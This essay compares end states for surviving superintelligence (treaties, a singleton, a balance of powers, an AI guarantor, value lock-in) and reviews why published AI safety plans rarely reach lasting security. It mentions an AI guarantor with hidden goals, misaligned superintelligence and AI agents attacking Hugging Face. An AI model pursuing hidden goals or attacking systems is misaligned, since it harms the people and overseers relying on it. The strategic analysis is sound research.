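A permanent treaty would change the world least. States would keep their governments, and inspectors would go on tracking chips and dangerous research, probably using much better AI. But a treaty with only a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Governments might rebuild it after a collapse, though a dangerous project could finish before they do. Bostrom points out that decades of fear about nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind.

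A treaty also covers only the dangers its negotiators knew about. If someone discovers a new way to cause mass destruction, members may have only days to restrict it. They could let a central body add technologies to the treaty's list of restricted technologies and enforce the change immediately, but a body that can restrict any technology in any country is close to being a world authority.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one supreme decision-maker, which can defeat any threat to its position and control major matters such as taxation and territory. The decision-maker could be a democratic world republic, a dictator or a superintelligent machine. A US government that won the AI race and used its lead to control AI development worldwide might also become such a decision-maker.

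A singleton can ban a dangerous project everywhere, because no rival state can shelter it. The policing could be extremely intrusive. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI checks the recordings and alerts officials to suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of world output. He takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But he expects that if attackers had already destroyed a few cities, people might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people would be in jail.

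The main disadvantage of a singleton is that nothing outside it can correct its mistakes. When a state ruins its economy or oppresses its people today, some people can leave, neighbours can overtake it, and better-run countries give reformers a model. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but its rulers could end that arrangement whenever they liked. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

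A balance of powers preserves those outside pressures. In such a world, many states have advanced AI, none can dominate the rest, and defences make most attacks fail. To reach it, researchers would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build.

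This end state fails if attackers have a lasting advantage in even one important field, and Bostrom accepts that they might, however far technology advances. States also remain free to compete, so one may eventually get far enough ahead to dominate the others, ending the balance and creating a singleton.

The fourth possibility is to have AI enforce the most important agreements, as it does after the transfer of authority in *AI 2040*. *Introducing Plan A* uses "sovereignty layer" for the powers that AI would take over and "policy layer" for those that humans would keep. The arrangement resembles a kind of singleton that Bostrom described in 2005, a superintelligence that maintains a few background conditions and that people hardly notice in daily life.

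An AI guarantor could prevent many disasters without constantly watching everyone, since it would mainly need to control weapons, large data centres and dangerous laboratories. It would have to watch individuals too if they could cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials. It could also make war less likely by holding a country to promises it made before it became stronger than its rivals.

The obvious danger is that an AI guaranteeing security has hidden goals, but even a perfectly aligned one needs a rule that separates ordinary politics from the protections it enforces. For example, cutting the budget for inspections is ordinary policy, but the effects could be grave. If the AI intervenes in such cases, it gradually takes over politics, but if it doesn't, people can dismantle their protection one budget at a time. Somebody must also decide who can amend the rules. If a majority of governments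 can, a reckless majority could remove the safeguard just before they need it, but if nobody can, there is no way to correct errors in the rules.

### Why AI could make mistakes permanent

An institution that can permanently rule out catastrophe must be able to defeat anyone who might evade or overthrow it, including people with good reasons to do so. The same power would also protect bad rulers or mistaken values if the institution had them.

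No past institution has been strong enough to preserve its goals indefinitely. Rulers die and their successors want different things, officials disobey, foreign armies invade, and later generations reinterpret founding texts. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. An institution could store its values as complete AI systems instead of written rules, and consult the original copies whenever a new case arose. Its AI workers would not age or rebel. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

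Ordinary error correction makes the claim about storage believable. Suppose each copy of the institution's values has a 0.1% chance of corruption each year, and every year the institution repairs damaged copies to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about three in a million, so the values would probably not survive a million years. With five copies, at least three would have to fail in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 100 million, which gives the values a 99% chance of surviving a million years. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Early mistakes matter so much because the same process would preserve a bad value equally well.

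Some permanence is desirable, because few people would want future governments to be free to bring back slavery or release an engineered plague. But if the rulers of 1700 could have fixed their values forever, many would have preserved slavery. It is therefore safer to make a few prohibitions permanent than to settle in detail how people should live.

It may also be worth accepting some risk in order to decide later. Suppose a permanent settlement made now has a 60% chance of having good values, and one made after more thought has an 80% chance. Waiting is better if the chance of surviving the wait is above 60/80, or 75%. With a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, that chance stays above 75% for about 140 years, but with a 1% risk it does so for less than 29. These figures are invented, but they show that lowering the yearly risk gives the world more time to decide.

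In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. This is good advice for most of a new institution's powers, but risky for its power to stop catastrophic projects. If that power lapsed on a fixed date, one government could leave everyone unprotected by refusing to agree on a replacement. A better rule would keep that power in force until members replaced it and let the others expire. Member states would also need a way to enforce the expiry, for instance by keeping control of the institution's data centres.

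### Time to decide what the future should be like

Ord proposes that once humanity reaches existential security, people should delay the largest decisions and spend a long time considering what kind of future would be best, without a war or a race rushing them. He calls this period the long reflection. He thinks people should be confident enough about the general direction before taking any step they could not reverse, but he doesn't expect them to settle every question first.

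MacAskill's more recent term, viatopia, refers to any society that is well placed to reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be, even if the society itself is not ideal. He would look for very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures that remain open, and careful procedures for major decisions. These criteria can conflict, since the controls that make risk very low also rule out some futures, and a society that kept every option open could still choose badly.

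One reasonable objection to a long reflection is that someone would have to enforce it. If one group started settling other star systems during the reflection, others might feel they had to follow, so somebody would need the power to prevent this. Whoever had that power might find reasons to prolong the reflection. The delay would also harm people who suffer under present arrangements more than people who benefit from them. And people might still disagree after centuries of discussion. A long reflection would be easier to defend if it delayed only irreversible decisions and left people free to change everything else.

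People could also use AI to prevent their own beliefs from changing. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant asks what would stop believers from telling an obedient AI to keep them faithful to their creed forever. Others might do the same to prove their loyalty. Another participant expects such creeds to change anyway over a few thousand years, and notes that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious wars. The first point relies on history from before AI could prevent such change. The second is more persuasive, but tolerance between groups wouldn't help a child whose parents had permanently fixed her beliefs. One suggested rule would prohibit people from making permanent commitments if they don't understand what they are giving up.

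A different proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One participant who favours the idea says people often object that a version of themselves with 1,000 years of extra thought might want things they now find alien. The participant proposes simulating many such versions, asking them to help the present person instead of pursuing their own wishes, and acting only where they agree. Even if this is safer, somebody would still have to choose how the simulations worked, and different choices could produce different answers.

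Any lasting settlement must also establish whether digital minds have rights and who can claim resources in space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario's epilogue lets wealth differences that predate advanced AI become permanent ownership of galaxies. To keep the question of ownership open, Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests an international understanding that seizing space resources is illegal under the Outer Space Treaty.

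### When technology improves faster than judgement

AI may bring these decisions forward without making people any better at them. AI can learn from failure when it works on chips or drugs, because engineers and doctors can test the results, but nobody can test in advance whether a constitution for the next million years is just. AI could therefore speed up technology far more than moral and philosophical judgement, which is hard to automate for the same reason as fuzzy alignment tasks.

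In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo expects social progress to move at a speed between that of people and that of AI assistants that think 100 times faster. People would feel that everything was changing very quickly, while the AI systems would find society slow and traditional.

If AI made scarce resources plentiful, that would remove some causes of conflict and leave people with more power to act on the rest. Some people think wars are mostly about scarce resources, and that this worry therefore exaggerates the importance of philosophy. But Europe's extensive trade with Russia did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, and a leader may care more about national greatness than about income.

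*AI 2040* relies partly on AI to supply the missing judgement. In the same online discussion, one of its authors thinks AI systems might become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the problems in the epilogue. The author agrees that this may be very difficult and may not happen by default, but hopes that many people will make progress during the years when they have access to expert-level AI. If they don't, they may struggle to tell good moral advice from advice that merely sounds wise. Comparing answers from systems that different developers had trained in different ways would be a useful check, and disagreement between them would be a reason to postpone anything irreversible.

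### Will the risk really fall?

All four end states are attempts to bring risk down to a very low level and keep it there. Thorstad, who thinks such a fall is unlikely, shows how much depends on it. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the value v. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) / r

If every century carries the same risk, removing a fraction of it from this century alone adds only that fraction of one century's value. At Ord's estimate of one in six, the future is worth five centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would raise that to six. But if the risk drops to one in 10,000 per century after this one, eliminating this century's risk is worth about 1,667 centuries. Getting safely through the arrival of AI is therefore far more valuable if people also make later centuries safe.

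Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a large drop in existential risk and finds them too weak. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but a misaligned superintelligence could follow them. Humanity may become wiser, but perhaps too slowly. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model predicts, but much of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations, so governments have a reason to spend too little.

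*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a more specific reason for optimism. If AI can keep an institution stable for millions of years, it can presumably enforce a ban on dangerous projects for as long. But Thorstad has argued elsewhere against expecting an intelligence explosion, and without one, AI might be too weak to provide this protection. Weaker AI would also be less dangerous, though engineered pandemics and any later black balls would still be threats.

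Others might reply that lasting security is worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk can fall almost to zero after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at one in six per century forever. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is then about 8%, almost all of it from the first case. People who care about the distant future should therefore plan for the world in which security is possible. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts could answer that 10% is much too high, and that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is a poor basis for policy.

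A plan still has to explain how it would reduce risk more than 1,600-fold, from one in six per century to one in 10,000. A treaty that members can leave probably can't do that, and neither can defences that stop most attacks. A world authority or an AI guarantor might, but those would be the hardest for people to correct. A cautious plan could begin with a treaty and strong defences, then make an AI guarantor permanent only after people had watched it work for decades under rules they could still change.

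## Why few published plans reach a secure state

Most published plans explain how to get through the arrival of superintelligence, but not why the world would stay safe afterwards. Of the main plans, only *AI 2040* describes an arrangement that its authors expect to last. In the table, "covered" means that a plan specifies who would act and how, and "touched on" means that it gives a partial answer or leaves the details for later. A step can be marked "covered" even if the plan for it is unrealistic.

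| Plan | Start | Enforcement | Use of the time | Test for going on | Misuse and conflict | Final authority | Lasting safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Touched on | Covered | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Absent | Touched on |
| *A Narrow Path* | Touched on | Covered | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Absent | Touched on |
| *AI 2040* | Touched on | Covered | Covered | Touched on | Covered | Covered | Covered |
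| Greenblatt and Larsen's handoff roadmap | Covered | Touched on | Covered | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Touched on |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Covered | Covered | Absent | Absent | Touched on | Absent | Absent |
| Defensive AI tools | Covered | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Absent | Touched on |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Covered | Touched on | Absent | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |

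These ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several by one grade. For example, *AI 2040* might deserve only "touched on" for final authority, because it leaves AI systems to settle conflicts by bargaining. But the general pattern is clear, with four plans covering the start, four covering enforcement, and only *AI 2040* covering any of the last three steps. Six of the seven don't say who should finally hold authority.

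### What other reviewers have found

Adam Jones of BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, read more than 50 plans and interviewed over ten researchers. He grouped the plans by approach, such as international agreements, sabotage, careful companies and stronger defences. He didn't count how many reach a secure state, but in *What makes a good AI safety plan* (2025) he calls most of them "pretty bad". Many assume that everyone will cooperate, leave the main problem for somebody to solve "somehow", or skip the hard parts.

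Jones thinks a plan should be sufficient to leave the world in a good state, cover every country for as long as the danger lasts, and be feasible. For him, feasibility generally rules out asking people to act strongly against their own interests. These requirements are hard to meet together because a sufficient plan has to restrain powerful companies and governments, which will usually make it look infeasible. Weaker restraints would look more feasible but would usually be insufficient.

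Many people in the field don't seem to have a complete plan either. An entrepreneur who had recently moved into AI safety asked roughly 30 people working on AI what the overall plan was and found no consensus. Many of them didn't think of their own work as part of a larger plan. The entrepreneur suggests testing a project by asking whether AI would be safe if the project succeeded completely. A perfect method for controlling AI would fail this test unless somebody made every developer use it. A good plan may still exist, but these conversations suggest that it isn't widely known.

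The companies building the most capable AI do badly too. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on six aspects of safety. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. One expert, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) reported that the previous edition, in December 2025, found that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence.

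The institute has campaigned for a pause, and the grades are expert opinions based mostly on public information. Missing information could explain some of the low marks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four companies did not answer the institute's survey. But Meta and Z.ai did answer, and they also failed. The experts considered evidence only up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Amodei called for a slower pace. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz was still asking in *AI #195* for any AI company with a better plan to tell him.

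### Why authors stop early

The best-documented reason is that a complete plan is extremely hard to write. Jones tried to build one from a list of risks and described the attempt for BlueDot. About five major risks led to around 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of ways to intervene. Ten interventions per step would give the planner 1,250 interventions and about 780,000 pairs that might conflict. Some clearly do conflict. For instance, restricting who can download powerful models makes misuse harder but leaves AI in fewer hands.

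Jones found that this method tended to produce a long list of generally good things to do, with little guidance on which mattered most. Even the best lists of risks left out much of what could go wrong once AI was aligned and nobody was using it maliciously, such as gradual disempowerment. A planner who starts from such a list of risks will probably stop too early without noticing.

Some authors openly postpone decisions that depend on facts nobody has yet. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens points out that Google DeepMind's approach mostly doesn't describe how more capable systems would behave. The company intends to work out how to handle them once it understands them better. Waiting is reasonable for technical details, but it doesn't justify saying nothing about authority. A plan could specify who should decide in different situations, such as when one company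 is far ahead or when several countries are level.

Other authors expect AI to finish the plan. Dickens (2026) writes in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that every leading AI company with an alignment plan wants to use AI to solve alignment. He thinks this is a terrible idea, because the companies are admitting that humans probably can't solve alignment in time and then relying on a method that nobody has shown to be reliable. He also says that senior alignment researchers at the companies consider it a very good plan. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap goes further by also leaving the overall strategy to the AI. In China, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rely on government guidance, which the Future of Life Institute says amounts to "complete passivity".

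Some researchers think planning is a poor use of time. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a handful said people in the field already spend too long on theories about how their work will have an impact. That view may be sensible for a researcher who is good at one technical problem, but somebody still has to check that the solutions fit together.

Companies may also gain little from publishing a plan, though none has given this as its reason. Critics can hold a company to a published commitment. Dickens and the Future of Life Institute both criticise Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause, and a company that had never made the pledge would have avoided that criticism. But the three companies with the highest grades in the index also disclose the most, so openness does improve a company's reputation somewhat. A company might also publish no plan because it doesn't have one,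 and outsiders usually can't tell whether it does.

Authors may avoid the final steps because those steps raise awkward questions about who would hold power. A company that said its own leaders should control superintelligence would alarm almost everyone, and one that said a foreign government should share control might anger its own government. *AI 2040* discusses who would hold power, and one critic objected that it would put a "cadre of elites" in charge. That reaction shows that answering the question can attract hostility, but it doesn't show that other authors left the question out for that reason.

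A detailed plan also gives readers more to mock than a vague one. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found *AI 2040* so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Another reader, Charlie Bullock, liked it but joked that he wanted to begin his next draft bill with a 25,000-word novella. A third doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres.

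*AI 2040* also received some of its strongest praise for its detail. Nate Soares of MIRI, who prefers a shutdown, called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, though he doubts that the plan would work. Fear of ridicule may discourage politicians and companies from writing such plans, but it is a less convincing explanation for why researchers who already publish unusual ideas rarely write them.

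### Is a complete plan worth writing?

The AI Futures Project argues that writing a detailed scenario exposes mistakes. While working on *AI 2040*, the team often had ideas that seemed good but conflicted with another part of the plan, so it had to choose between them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* compares the team's work to the planning for the Normandy invasion. The planners knew that events would soon diverge from the plan, but they could not have coordinated such a large operation without one. The team also complains that most AI policy papers avoid making real claims about the future.

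Even a flawed plan can show people what to work on. If a plan clearly depends on an inspection system nobody has built, engineers and donors know what is missing. But if a plan becomes too popular, people may stop looking for alternatives and all make the same mistake.

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2023 for a playbook instead, which BlueDot lists among the approaches that "muddle through". He thinks a plan makes sense when failure is nearly certain without one, as when someone wants to start a company. He doesn't think AI is like that, because humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding a takeover even without much more effort. He therefore recommends four kinds of work that can each help even if people neglect the others: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, careful AI companies, and better information security. (He disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic.)

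Whether a playbook is enough depends partly on how high the risk is to begin with. If each of the four kinds of work removed a tenth of the remaining risk, together they would reduce a 20% risk to about 13%. Dickens guesses that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have an 80% chance of causing human extinction. The same four would reduce that to about 52%, so someone who agrees with him needs a much more ambitious plan. Even an optimist would need a plan for keeping the risk low afterwards.

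Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the UK government, argues more strongly against comprehensive plans in his nine objections to *AI 2040*. He says governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, whereas a step-by-step plan for AI and the whole economy resembles central planning. He also objects that *AI 2040* combines many disputed assumptions, including very fast growth and quick adoption of robots, and uses them to justify drastic measures. A detailed story can make such assumptions seem more coherent than they are. Krier would rely mostly on trial and error, with precautions against a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

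The AI Futures Project replies that its plan would leave much more room for trial and error than a race would. Companies would have about ten years to try different alignment methods instead of a few months at most. Private companies would still develop AI, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. The team also argues that the US government already has great power over AI companies, and that transparency would let the public see how it used that power. The team concedes that its scenario does not separate predictions from recommendations as clearly as it would like.

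Some readers thought the reply treated fair disagreements as misrepresentations. One pointed out that compulsory transparency would be an enormous change at the start, so a critic could reasonably say that the plan commits governments to too much too soon. One author suggested that Krier disagrees mainly because he doesn't expect superintelligence as they understand it. That first reader does expect it and is still sceptical of the proposals, so this can't be the whole explanation.

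Krier is right that nobody should set permit prices or a citizens' dividend for 2035 now. But trial and error works only if people survive their errors, which is presumably why he makes an exception for engineered diseases. Anyone who thinks misaligned superintelligence belongs in the same category should want a plan for irreversible decisions, while letting most of the economy adapt.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve *AI 2040* before its release, calls it an optimistic forecast and says readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. He would also have removed the dates, because he thinks people focus on 2040 and ignore the more valuable details. He would prefer a slower handoff to AI as well. Thomas Larsen points to a supplement that separates the hopes from the predictions. Mowshowitz replies that a story like this needs dates, and that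 critics would have mocked it for leaving them out.

A supplement helps careful readers, but most people will know only a short summary. A separate document for the recommendations would be clearer. It could give the assumptions behind each one and say what governments should do if an assumption proves false. The story could then illustrate one way events might unfold without appearing to be the plan.

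### Several routes instead of one

Dickens proposed something similar in June 2026. He calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows one path to aligned superintelligence and fails if any step fails. A "breadth-first" plan includes several actions that depend on different conditions, so that some can work even if others don't. As an example of depth, he uses Google DeepMind's April 2025 approach, which he thinks is the best from a leading company, though he hasn't checked for newer ones. He says it depends on at least eight conditions:

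1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to find protections against them.
3. Google or someone else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, or people can easily spot that it isn't, or it can do the work safely anyway.
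6. Google spends enough compute on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. AI capable enough to solve alignment is not already an existential threat.
8. AI can solve alignment before it becomes superintelligent.

If each of the eight conditions has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To reach 90% overall, each would need a chance of about 98.7%. If each had only a 70% chance, the total would fall to about 6%. Dickens gives no probabilities, and the conditions are not really independent. For instance, predictable progress also makes it more likely that there will be time to find protections. If the conditions had a 90% chance each and were all true or false together, the overall chance would be 90%.

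A plan is more likely to succeed if it has several routes and needs only one of them to work. If three independent routes each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The benefit is smaller if the routes can fail for the same reason. Suppose each route still has a 40% chance overall, but there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives too soon for any of them to work. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, and if they always succeed or fail together, it is 40%.

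Pursuing several routes also divides money and attention. Three independent routes with at least a 16% chance each are still more likely to produce a success than a single route with a 40% chance, so each route's chance can fall a long way before dividing resources does more harm than good. But some routes damage others. A company that races to gain a lead makes a halt harder to negotiate, and protecting data centres from sabotage weakens deterrence. Other routes work well together. BlueDot notes, for example, that better defences can deal with the few attackers whom deterrence doesn't stop.

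Google DeepMind's approach already has some breadth, since the company tries both to align its models and to limit the damage if one is misaligned. Dickens wants companies to say what they would do if a main step failed, and governments to require separate plans for different speeds of AI progress. He considers Barnett and Scher's report the broadest published plan because it covers how to reach a good outcome from each of four scenarios. A commenter on his essay suggests adding cheap measures that don't interfere with anything else, such as paying people to write stories about well-behaved AI for use in training.

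Dickens thinks breadth matters most at the first choice of strategy, because those branches cover the most possible futures. Trying several routes is a good way to improve the odds of getting aligned AI, but every route eventually needs an answer to who holds authority and why the risk stays low. If three routes give a 78% chance of reaching aligned superintelligence, and the world then has a 50% chance of handling those two questions well, the overall chance of security is 39%. Adding a fourth route would raise it to about 44%, while increasing the 50% chance to 75% would raise it to about 59%.
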